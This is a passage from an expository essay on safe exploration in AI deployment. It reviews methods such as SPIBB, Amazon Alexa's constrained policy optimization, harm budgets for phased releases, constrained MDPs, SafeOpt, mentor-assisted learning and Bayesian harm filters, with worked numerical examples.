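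The third method keeps the baseline wherever there are few records. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) call it SPIBB, after the paper's title, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. The method counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the baseline did. Among the other actions, the new policy may choose whichever looks best.

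Their experiments show why this helps. In one, a simulated agent crossed a grid of 25 squares and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Laroche and colleagues generated a set of records, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's performance, repeating the process 100,000 times. Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but quite often produced a disastrous policy. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that even large sets of records contained them only once or twice, and one lucky result could make a bad action look excellent. A rival method that penalized rarely tried actions also did very well on average, but with few records its worst 1 per cent of runs fell below the baseline. With a suitable threshold, SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1 per cent.

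The formal guarantee requires far more data than these results suggest. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges it to give the number of observations needed for each action in each situation. For the 25-square grid, about 33 million are needed to be 95 per cent confident of coming within 0.1 of the baseline, although a threshold of 20 was enough in the experiments. The evidence that SPIBB is safe for anything as complex as a chatbot would therefore have to come from trying it.

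None of these methods produces failure data about flagged outputs if the baseline blocks them all, so the developer has to do some exploring first. With SPIBB, for example, the count would be zero and the algorithm would copy the filter's decision every time.

### Amazon's limits on changes in behaviour

In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee and Lee (2022), who worked at Amazon Alexa, describe how a company might control such exploration in a commercial voice assistant. The assistant has to decide which of thousands of "skills", or small applications, should handle each request. It learns from signs of whether users were satisfied, and a new version optimized too aggressively for those signs can mishandle requests that earlier versions handled well.

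Their limits apply to how much the assistant's behaviour changes. For each request, they take the absolute difference between the old and new policies' probabilities of choosing each skill, add up these differences, halve the total and subtract it from 1. A score of 1 means identical behaviour. If the old policy chose one skill 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and the new one chooses them 85 and 15 per cent of the time, the score is 0.95.

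Each subject area, or domain, can have its own permitted range. In the most detailed of three sets of limits, shopping, home automation and notifications had to score between 0.99 and 1.00, music between 0.90 and 0.97, and knowledge questions between 0.80 and 0.95. The upper limits are unusual because they require the new policy to behave differently in at least 3 per cent of music choices and 5 per cent of knowledge choices. The company required exploration in domains where mistakes do little harm and allowed almost none where mistakes are more serious.

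Kachuee and Lee tested this on about 40 million recorded samples from 27 domains. Their method penalized the policy during training whenever it left its permitted range, and adjusted the size of the penalty according to its effect on a separate batch of data. Compared with training without limits, the method reduced violations by 78 per cent when every domain counted equally, and by 90 per cent when every sample did. It did not prevent all violations, but it lowered the normalized reward only slightly, from 89.45 to 88.41.

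They also ran a live test in two one-week phases, each with about 6 million customers, half of whom kept the existing system. Both the new method and an older one were meant to match the existing system's choices 99 per cent of the time. The older method matched 98.13 per cent of them and had no measurable effect on the reward. The new one matched 99.11 per cent and raised the reward by 0.19 per cent, a statistically significant gain. The live test used the same limit for every domain, so it doesn't show how the looser limits for music and knowledge would have worked with real customers.

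The study is good evidence that a developer can limit how much a very large service changes, but weaker evidence about harm, which Kachuee and Lee did not measure. Even a 1 per cent change affects many requests at this scale. If each of the 3 million customers on the new system had made only ten requests in the week, the system would have handled about 270,000 of them differently. Whether that matters depends on which requests they were. The limits also depend on experts, who divide the requests into domains and decide which domains are critical. Here, the critical domains were those that mattered most to the business. A wrong answer to a knowledge question about drug doses could do far more damage than a wrong purchase, but it would fall in the domain where the limits allowed the most experimentation.

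### When the baseline is harmful

A limit set relative to the baseline permits whatever harm the baseline already causes. If the current assistant gives dangerous advice to a hundred people a day, a new version that does the same satisfies the rule. Users may never have agreed to that level of harm, and may not know about it.

Copying a bad baseline also makes it slower to fix. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, SPIBB was too cautious to improve much on a poor baseline from small sets of records, and ordinary training did better. If the baseline occasionally takes a harmful action, the strict version of SPIBB must keep taking it just as often until the records contain enough cases. A looser version may take a rare action less often than the baseline but never more often. It lacks the formal guarantee, but it was safer and more effective in most of the experiments. This asymmetry seems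 right for a developer worried about harm, who should need less evidence to stop doing something than to start.

Applying the percentage directly to harm instead, so that a new system may cause at most 1 per cent more harm than the old one, would perversely give the most freedom to the developers with the worst records. A developer whose product injures 10,000 people a year could injure another 100 in experiments, but one whose product injures nobody could not experiment at all.

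The baseline can also drift. Kachuee and Lee compare each new policy with the one currently in use, and such systems update often. If every update changes 1 per cent of choices, after 50 updates the assistant could be making up to half its choices differently from the original, even though no single update broke the limit. Safety can decline in the same gradual way if each version may be slightly worse than the last. The obvious remedy is to compare every new version with a fixed standard. Thomas and colleagues' method permits this because the developer can set the minimum at any level, even well above the current system's performance. But the developer then needs a reason other than current performance for choosing that level.

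### When good answers pay for injuries

The more serious problem is that the rule adds the value of all outputs together. The invented developer's filter withholds 2,000 outputs a day, of which about 1 in 20 would do harm. In this example, the assistant produces 200,000 outputs a day in all, worth 0.9 each on average, and the developer may lose 1 per cent of their total value. If it assumes that every flagged output is worth nothing, it can let all 2,000 through, because the other 198,000 are worth 198,000 × 0.9 = 178,200, which is exactly 99 per cent of the usual total. The developer would be following the rule while about a hundred people a day came to harm.

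An injury seems worse than a worthless answer, so it should count as, say, −100. A trial could then reduce the budget by 100.891, which takes about 11,210 baseline rounds to accumulate. The developer could let through only about 18 flagged outputs a day, and would harm about one person.

However, this result depends on where zero is on the scale. Suppose we add 100 to every value, so that an injury counts as 0 and an average answer as 100.9. The differences between outcomes stay the same, so an injury is just as bad as before. But 1 per cent of 100.9 is 1.009, a trial uses up at most 99.891, and the developer again needs only 99 baseline rounds for each trial. It can let through 2,000 outputs a day and harm a hundred people. Conservative UCB in its published form requires a scale like this one, with no rewards below zero. A percentage makes sense for revenue, where zero means no money. A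 mixture of helpful answers and injuries has no natural zero, so "1 per cent of performance" has no definite meaning until somebody picks one.

Adding up performance over time causes a similar problem. Under a 1 per cent limit, a system that has matched the baseline for a year can then fail completely for more than three and a half days. Du and colleagues mention other researchers' work on stage-wise limits, which require the expected reward to stay above a set level at every step, so that past success can't offset present failure. These limits are stricter, but they still average over everyone the system might be serving at that moment.

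The best reply is to keep harm out of the total by training for helpfulness under a separate limit on harm, which applies however helpful the model is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) does this for language models with a procedure much like that of Thomas and colleagues. It trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses another part to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the procedure returns no model.

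This prevents good answers from offsetting injuries, but a strict limit requires a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, a developer needs about 30,000 test outputs, none of them harmful, and someone who can tell that they are harmless.

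## The view that total harm should be capped before release

A developer can also limit the total harm, regardless of how well the old system performs. It sets a harm budget before the release and plans to stop the deployment before the harm exceeds that budget. It can't guarantee this, because nobody knows in advance how much harm a new version will do, so it also decides how much risk of ruin to accept, meaning the probability that the harm exceeds the budget.

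A harm budget makes people decide before release how much harm is acceptable. Under a rule of "withdraw when harm appears", they decide during an incident, when they have a product to defend.

### From a budget to a number of users

Suppose the invented developer caps total harm at 10 people and estimates that 1 flagged output in 20 harms someone. Letting 200 flagged outputs through would harm 10 people on average, but would have about a 40 per cent chance of harming more than 10. Letting 120 through would cut that chance to about 4 per cent. The estimate may also be wrong. If the true rate is 1 in 10, letting 120 through would have about a 65 per cent chance of exceeding the cap.

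A developer that learned of every harm at once could simply stop at the tenth. In practice it releases to a group of users and waits for results, so it has to choose the size of the group before it knows how they will fare. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose a method for making this choice at each stage of a phased release. They wrote it for technology companies, whose guidelines for such releases are often too vague to produce a schedule. Caution has a price for these companies, because users wait longer for good features. The method therefore tries to reach half of all users as fast as the budget allows. (An even split gives the most precise comparison between the new version and the old one.)

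The cost of a release is the sum, over everyone who receives the new version, of how much worse they fare than they would have with the old one. Let *C* be this total, *B* the budget and *δ* the tolerated risk of ruin. The requirement is

probability that *C* reaches *B* ≤ *δ*.

The method estimates *C* from a control group that keeps the old version. *C* can't be observed directly because no user receives both versions at once.

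The developer then divides *δ* among the stages. Let *Δ*₁ be the risk of ruin it accepts in stage 1, *Δ*₂ the risk it accepts in stage 2 if the budget has lasted until then, and so on up to the last stage, *T*. The budget lasts to the end with a probability of at least (1 − *Δ*₁)(1 − *Δ*₂)…(1 − *Δ*ₜ), where the last factor belongs to stage *T*, so the developer needs

1 − (1 − *Δ*₁)(1 − *Δ*₂)…(1 − *Δ*ₜ) ≤ *δ*.

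If each of the *T* stages gets the same share, that share is 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*T*). For a *δ* of 5 per cent and ten stages, it is 1 − 0.95^0.1, or about 0.51 per cent. A developer that doesn't know the number of stages in advance can accept about 3.1 per cent in stage 1, a quarter of that in stage 2, a ninth of it in stage 3 and so on, and the total will stay within 5 per cent however many stages there are.

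Each stage then runs as follows:

1. The method updates its beliefs about the average outcome under each version, combining what the developer believed beforehand with the results so far.
2. It estimates the cost to date, and so the budget left.
3. It predicts the total cost after the stage for groups of different sizes, treating the uncertainty as a bell curve, and finds the largest group for which the risk of ruin stays within that stage's share. This takes only the solution of a quadratic equation. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version in this stage.
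4. The developer releases the new version to that many randomly chosen users, observes both groups and goes back to step 1.

The groups can grow quickly. In one of their simulations, 500 users arrive at each stage, the budget is 500 units, and *δ* is 5 per cent over ten stages. The developer starts with almost no idea how good either version is, so the method has to allow for a loss of about 36 units per user and gives the new version to only 13 people in the first stage. If the average outcome is zero for both those 13 and the control group, the formula allows 206 people in the second stage and the maximum of 250 in the third.

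A developer that expects to fix the new version during the release can hold back some of the budget for later stages. Li and colleagues simulated a version that began worse than the old one and gradually became better. Holding back budget made the release faster overall, because some of it was left when the version improved. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the release sometimes never reached half of the users.

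### How well the cap holds

To test the cap, Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases under each of several conditions, with the tolerated risk of ruin set at 5 per cent. The actual risk was usually about 1.2 per cent. It hardly changed when outcomes were all-or-nothing, or when extreme outcomes were more common than a bell curve predicts.

When the new version became one unit worse at every stage, total harm exceeded the cap in about 18 per cent of the runs. The method predicts each stage from the earlier ones, so its predictions lag behind a steady decline. An AI release can get worse in this way even if the model never changes, because people who attack its safeguards learn from one another.

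Rare, severe harms are also a problem. Suppose that the new version in the example above does 10,000 units of harm to one user in 10,000 and none to anyone else. The early results would probably show no harm, and the method would expand the release to half of the users by the third stage. About 2,200 people would receive the new version over the ten stages. There would be a 20 per cent chance that at least one of them suffered the harm, and a single case would be 20 times the budget. Even when the guarantee holds, *δ* limits only how often the harm exceeds the budget, not by how much.

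Li and colleagues also describe a version of the method that replaces the bell curve assumption with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. To keep a stage's risk at 0.51 per cent, the expected total must then stay 13.9 standard deviations below the budget, compared with 2.6 for a bell curve, so the release would be far slower. The developer would still have to estimate the variance, which it will badly underestimate if the severe cases have not happened yet.

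The guarantee also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on what happens to another. This is reasonable for a new button on a web page but doubtful for an AI system. A trick that defeats a filter can spread to thousands of users in a day, and an agent can damage the computers of people who have never used it.

The method's only comparison with a real release uses a LinkedIn feature released in six stages. Individual records were private, so Li and colleagues simulated users from the average and variance at each stage. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a stated budget. It roughly matched the method's schedule for a budget of 1,500 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, if the developer may use only 400 of that budget in the early stages. Li and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the method to work out what budget a past schedule implied, which would help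 in judging companies that never state one. But the LinkedIn release was a poor test of the cap, because the new version did at least as well as the old one, on average, at every stage.

### Training under a limit

Li and colleagues cap harm by choosing how many people receive a version. A developer can also build a limit into the way the system learns. The standard model for this in safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The constrained kind also gives each action a cost. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, define the problem as finding the policy that achieves

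the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*.

The totals cover one episode, such as a conversation or a task.

The usual way to solve this is to put a price, *λ*, on cost. The system trains to maximize reward minus *λ* times cost, and the price then changes according to how the resulting policy performs:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (expected cost − *d*),

where *η* is a small step size and *λ* may not fall below zero. If *d* is 2, the current policy costs 5 per episode and *η* is 0.1, the price rises by 0.3. An action that earns 10 and costs 4 is worth 6 when the price is 1, but −2 when the price is 3, so a high enough price makes the system give it up. Once the expected cost is below *d*, the price starts to fall.

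### Three meanings of a harm limit

Saying that a system "learns within a limit" can mean that the finished policy respects the limit, that the system respects it on average while learning, or that the system respects it at every step. These meanings imply very different levels of protection for people who use the system while it is learning.

A limit on the finished policy protects only later users. Liu and colleagues calculate how many episodes it takes to learn a nearly optimal policy of this kind. If the finished policy may exceed the limit by a small amount *ε*, the number is of the order of

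*SAH*³/*ε*²,

for *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, which is no more than learning without a limit would take. If the finished policy must respect the limit exactly, the number rises to the order of

*SAH*⁵/(*ε*²*ζ*²),

where *ζ* is how far below the limit the safest possible policy stays. With ten steps and a *ζ* of 0.5, this is 400 times as many episodes, if we ignore constants and logarithms. In both cases, the policies that the system tries along the way may break the limit.

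An average over the learning period can hide a lot of harm. Suppose the limit is 2 per episode on average, and successive episodes have expected harm of 4, 0, 4 and 0. The average meets the limit, although every second episode was unsafe. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation, and point out that driving too carefully tomorrow does not make up for crashing into a wall today. Methods that adjust a penalty on harm are prone to it, because a harmful episode raises the penalty, the system becomes too cautious, the penalty falls, and the harm returns.

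Müller and colleagues instead add up only the excess above the limit, which in this example is 2 for each unsafe episode. They also add a term to the training objective that damps the swings. They prove that the total excess then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess falls towards zero, although early episodes can still be unsafe. In simulations of small problems, their method behaved as the proof predicts, but methods without the extra term did not.

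Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, apply the limit to individual steps. They count an action as safe only if its expected harm is within the limit and every state it might lead to also offers a safe action. This excludes actions that are harmless in themselves but could leave the system with only harmful options. Their algorithm can start without a known safe policy, but it can identify some unsafe actions only by taking them. In the worst case, the total harm above the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes produce about twice the excess. If every action that exceeds the limit does so by a clear margin, the excess grows much more slowly.

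Under the strictest guarantee, no unsafe policy is allowed, even during learning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

### Limits that hold throughout learning

A system that must never exceed the limit needs a safe policy to start from. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that without prior knowledge nobody can certify any policy as safe, because any action might have any consequence. Most of these methods therefore assume that the developer already has a safe policy. The invented developer has one, at least for ordinary questions, because it can keep withholding everything the filter flags. The assumption is less reliable for an agent halfway through moving a customer's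 records, since stopping there may also do damage.

In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm uses a safe policy until it has enough data to confirm that the policy is safe by a sufficient margin. It then tries other policies, estimating their rewards optimistically and their safety pessimistically. In the simplest case they analyse, the number of rounds spent on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, but it is inversely proportional to the square of the safety margin, so halving the margin may quadruple it. The limit applies to each episode as a whole, which Kitamura and colleagues think is often more sensible than a limit on each step. For example, a drone can use a lot of power for a moment without harm, as long as it doesn't run out.

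Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the safe policy as a backup during each episode. Before the system acts, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further harm if the system takes the proposed action and then hands control to the safe policy. If the sum reaches the limit, *d*, the safe policy takes over immediately. With a limit of 10 and harm so far of 6, the system carries on if the forecast is 3, but the safe policy takes over if it is 5. The system can also try riskier behaviour in a learned simulation of its surroundings without hurting anyone.

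Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the safe policy came from training under slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five. They also used it to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the original policy and remained within the limit. This is good evidence that the approach can work outside a simulation. But someone can put a race car back at the start after every run, while a deployed assistant seldom gets such a reset. Wendl and colleagues say that learning without resets remains an open problem.

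Vignola and colleagues also let a system learn within a limit, but they draw many possible models of how the world works and require each new policy to stay within the limit in all of them. The policy will then be safe in reality if at least one model is close enough to the truth. If each model has a 1 per cent chance of being close enough, 299 models give 95 per cent confidence that at least one is. Their proof can require many more models, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice.

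A compromise is to tolerate limited violations at the start. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a proof for an algorithm that starts with an estimation phase, in which each policy may exceed the limit by no more than a set amount. With high probability, every later policy stays within the limit. The total excess is therefore at most that amount times the number of episodes in the estimation phase. This is close to a harm budget, because the developer can calculate the maximum total excess in advance.

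### Expected harm and actual harm

Most of these guarantees concern expected harm, which can be low even when a terrible outcome is possible. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 units of harm has the same expected harm as a certainty of 1 unit.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that actually occurs. Their main example is choosing a drug dose. A larger dose is more toxic on average and also has less predictable effects, so a dose with an acceptable average can still poison some patients. Their algorithm requires the actual cost in each round to stay within a limit, *τ*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. It ensures this by choosing a dose that satisfies

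*g* × (expected cost at full dose + *κ*√(2 ln(1/*δ*))) ≤ *τ*,

where *g* is the strength of the dose's effect as a fraction of the full effect, and *κ* describes how much outcomes vary. Suppose that *τ* is 1, *κ* is 1 and the expected cost at full dose is 0.5. A rule about expected cost permits the full dose. For a *δ* of 1 per cent, the added margin is about 3.0, so the rule about actual cost permits only 28 per cent of the full effect.

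In Dragazis and Pacchiano's simulations, the actual harm exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds under their algorithm, and in 13 to 24 per cent, depending on the limit, under a method that limited only the expected harm. They also tested their algorithm on records of ageing batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the harm, but for that test they reported how much reward it gave up, not how often it exceeded the limit.

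The difference in the simulations is large enough to matter, but the method depends on being able to reduce the dose. In the model, a dose of zero is always safe, and the developer knows in advance how the effect grows with the dose. Someone deciding whether to show a flagged output seldom has a similar quantity to adjust.

Even a strict limit on each outcome doesn't cap the total. If 0.02 per cent of a million daily interactions exceed the limit, that is 200 a day for as long as the system runs. But a cap on the total may let all the permitted harm fall on a few people, so a developer that wants to prevent both problems needs both limits.

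### How large the budget should be

The method of Li and colleagues takes *B* and *δ* as given. It works as well for a budget of 10,000 injuries as for a budget of 10, so a developer can follow it perfectly and still do far too much harm. A company testing a web page can work out how much revenue it can afford to lose, but there is no comparable way to work out how many injuries are acceptable, particularly when the injured people are not the ones who gain from the experiment. A defensible figure would have to depend on how much later harm the failure data are likely to prevent, which is very uncertain.

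A budget for one release may also give a misleading impression of the total harm. A company that makes 50 releases a year, each with a budget of 10 harmed people, allows up to 500 people to be harmed that year. If each release has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its budget (its risk of ruin) and the releases are independent, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will. The cap should therefore cover a period of time as well as a single release. Li and colleagues also measure harm relative to the old version, so their budget excludes any harm the old version was already doing.

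The cap is still useful because outsiders can argue that a published figure is too high, and an auditor can check whether the release schedule was consistent with it. They can do neither with a promise to keep risks "sufficiently" low. But the cap controls harm only as well as the company can count it, and publishing a figure does not make that amount of harm acceptable.

### Adding up unlike harms

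Like a limit on lost performance, the basic method of Li and colleagues lets gains for some people offset injuries to others. But their method also works with other ways of scoring outcomes, including one that counts only harm, so a developer can avoid this offsetting.

The developer then needs a common unit of harm. It might count a wrong invoice as 1, a leak of private messages as 50 and a serious injury as 1,000. If total harm must stay below a budget of 500, the developer could tolerate 499 wrong invoices or 9 leaks, but not one serious injury. If a leak counts as only 5, the developer could tolerate 99 leaks under the same budget. The weights can therefore matter more than the budget, and they are much easier to overlook.

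If each kind of harm has its own cap, the developer doesn't have to weigh financial losses against injuries. Constrained Markov decision processes can include separate caps, and Müller and colleagues give each kind of harm its own limit and its own penalty. In a phased release, the developer could calculate the largest safe group for each kind of harm and use the smallest. However, the risks of exceeding each cap add up. With six caps and a 1 per cent tolerance for each, the chance of exceeding at least one can be as high as 6 per cent. The developer also has to justify six caps instead of one.

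Separate caps for minor errors and serious injuries seem better to me than a single total, mainly because a single total would allow more serious injuries when there are few minor errors.

Deaths are the hardest case, because many people would want a budget of zero and no tolerance for exceeding it. If *δ* is zero, the formula allows no users at any stage, because a bell curve gives every total some probability. A developer that wants to release anything must then either accept some probability of a death or show some other way that the system cannot cause one.

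## The view that no irreversible harm may be risked

If no number of deaths seems acceptable, a developer could refuse to risk any. On this view, it may allow outputs that could cause a wrong invoice or a wasted afternoon, because someone can put those right, but not actions that could do serious permanent damage. This rule is hard to follow because a system usually learns which actions are dangerous by trying them.

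### Why a budget fails for such harms

A harm budget offers little protection against a harm so large that a single event exceeds it. For example, an agent that deletes a hospital's only copy of its patient records may go from causing no harm to far exceeding the budget in one step.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) explain that methods which keep performance above a baseline, such as Conservative UCB, have a similar weakness because they generally assume that a single step can do only limited damage.

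A single irreversible event can also end the learning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The system can't undo its choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some definitions of regret don't capture this failure because they compare the system only with the best it could do from its current state. A system in Hell then counts as a success, since every action there is equally bad.

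### The rule of three

Could a developer show by testing that a catastrophe is too rare to worry about? If a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure,

95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, a developer needs about 30 million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in ten million. The hypothetical developer, whose filter withholds 2,000 outputs a day, would need 41 years to collect them even if it let every flagged output through.

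Running the trials also risks causing the kind of catastrophe they are meant to rule out. If the true rate is one catastrophe per ten million trials, 30 million trials have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one. The rule assumes that trials are independent and conditions stay constant, which is seldom true in real use.

### Finding the unsafe options by trial

Learning by trial does less harm if the developer only wants to identify the dangerous options. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit problem in which each option has its own fixed probability of doing damage. In the strictest version, the algorithm discards an option the first time that option does damage. It never discards a perfectly safe option, and it finds all the unsafe ones in a finite expected time. On average, it uses an unsafe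 option with damage probability *μ* at most 1/*μ* times, so the expected exposure to unsafe options is bounded however long the system runs.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of flagged output. Five of them cause harm one time in a hundred, and the others never do. If the developer keeps choosing at random among the kinds it hasn't discarded, finding all five harmful kinds will take about 22,200 trials on average. At most 500 of those trials, on average, will involve a harmful kind, and exactly five people will be harmed.

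If the developer can tolerate a low rate of damage, a single damaging event is not enough to discard an option. The algorithm weighs the evidence that the option's damage rate is above the tolerance against the evidence that it is comfortably below, and discards the option when the evidence for the higher rate is strong enough. Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 options with damage rates between 0 and 20 per cent and a tolerance of 10 per cent. Settings that discarded options sooner reduced exposure to unsafe options but also discarded more safe ones.

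This result is attractive for reversible harms, since five wrong invoices are a small harm to accept for learning which kinds of output to block permanently. But the algorithm discovers each unsafe option through the damage that option does, and Castellano and colleagues accept that some damage during training is unavoidable. If the damage is a death, five people die before the algorithm learns what to block. A developer unwilling to accept those deaths has to know something about an action before trying it.

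### Expanding from what is already safe

That knowledge can come from similar actions. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt and applied it to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord as a therapy. It starts from at least one setting that the developer knows to be safe, and then repeats these steps:

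1. It uses the results so far to estimate how every setting would perform, with a range that probably contains the true value.
2. It counts a new setting as safe if it is close enough to one already known to be safe that performance can't fall below the minimum in between.
3. Among the safe settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set.
4. It tests whichever of these it is most uncertain about.

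In its common form, step 2 accepts a setting *a* if there is a safe setting *z* for which

(lower end of the range at *z*) − *L* × (distance from *z* to *a*) ≥ minimum,

where *L* is the fastest rate at which performance can change. Suppose the minimum is 0, *L* is 2, and a stimulator set to 3 performs at 4 or better. Every setting between 1 and 5 is then safe. If a test at 5 shows performance of at least 3 there, the safe range extends to 6.5.

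The method therefore assumes a safe starting point and a known limit on how abruptly results can change. If both assumptions hold, every setting it tests is safe with high probability. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety limits at once and proves that the safe set grows after a finite number of tests unless it can't grow further. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the method to the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft, starting from settings known to be safe.

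SafeOpt can still miss the best option because, as *BOATS* (2024) points out, it may never find a safe region separated from its starting point by an unsafe one. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a rule that seeks information only about the best setting may also stop exploring the edge of the safe set before the set is as large as it could be. The paper therefore combines that rule with one that explores the edge.

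For a language model, the larger problem is deciding what counts as close. A stimulator set to 5.1 will probably act much like one set to 5, but changing a recommended drug dose from 5 milligrams to 50 adds only one character to the answer and may kill the patient.

### Abstaining when uncertain

Liaw and Plaut give the system a choice between following its existing policy and abstaining. The reward for abstaining is always 0. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and the system learns what it is only by acting. They represent each request as a point and measure how unfamiliar it is by its distance from a familiar centre. They assume that the policy earns a positive reward at the centre and that its reward changes no faster than a known rate as requests become less familiar.

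They prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar requests are common enough to make the average distance from the centre infinite, then for some rewards, any algorithm that always acts on the first request has infinite expected regret. But if every request is far from the centre, no algorithm, however cautious, can be sure of learning when to act, because any informative trial might be disastrous.

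Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a trusted region around the centre and abstains on everything outside it. It divides the region into small cells and acts on requests in each cell until even a favourable reading of the results implies that acting there does harm, after which it always abstains in that cell. If the requests keep coming from the same distribution, the average regret per round falls towards zero.

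Liaw and Plaut compared this cautious algorithm with always acting, always abstaining and a standard bandit algorithm in simulations of up to 500,000 rounds. The policy worked either everywhere or only near the centre, and very unfamiliar requests were either rare or fairly common. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. The standard algorithm did well in three, but did terribly when the policy worked only near the centre and very unfamiliar requests were fairly common.

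However, this algorithm will do some harm inside the trusted region, because it acts there until it has evidence of harm. The region only limits how bad each mistake can be. Its radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds. If reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, no action can lose much more than 14 units, which is little compared with a million rounds but could still be a serious injury. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can make up for any of them. A developer who thinks nothing makes up for a death would have to draw the region so that no action inside it could cause one.

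### Asking a supervisor

A system can learn what to do in an unfamiliar situation without experimenting if a supervisor is available. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call this person a mentor. When the system asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do, and the system copies them.

They score each round by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and multiply the scores together. A system that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The total risk over the whole run therefore has to stay close to the mentor's, and it is not enough for the average risk to become small.

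The main assumption, "local generalization", is that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. The algorithm proposes an action based on the mentor's earlier answers, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the algorithm queries the mentor. It also occasionally queries the mentor at random, which keeps its proposals accurate.

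Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, any system whose rate of asking the mentor falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run, even if the mentor never would. This is because the right action might change without any pattern from one small group of situations to the next, so knowing the answer in one group doesn't help in another. But if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

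The guarantee depends on how safely the mentor acts. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no one can supervise an application with near-perfect safety, it may be better not to build it.

Their first algorithm avoids catastrophe but isn't required to be useful. The later paper, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, covers systems that nobody can reset and whose actions have lasting effects. It compares the system's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a system stuck in Hell gets no credit for doing as well as Hell allows. The average shortfall and the rate at which the system asks the mentor for help both approach zero. This is probably the strongest theoretical result for the view, because it shows that a system can learn to be useful without first trying the actions that would ruin it.

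### Blocking whatever a plausible theory says is dangerous

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will do harm. Each theory has a weight, which rises when the theory predicts the data well. The filter blocks the action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the probability of harm above a threshold.

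Suppose three theories have weights of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and they give the chance of harm as 0.1, 1 and 60 per cent. The weighted average is about 3.3 per cent, so a filter that averaged the theories would allow the action at a threshold of 5 per cent. The cautious filter blocks it if the third theory counts as plausible. A theory counts if its weight is at least a share *α* of the combined weight of that theory and all the likelier ones. The third theory's share is 5 per cent, so the filter blocks the action if *α* is 4 per cent and allows it if *α* is 10 per cent.

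The method assumes that the true theory is among those considered and starts with nonzero weight. If *α* is less than *δ* times that starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories at any step, even if the data change as the system acts.

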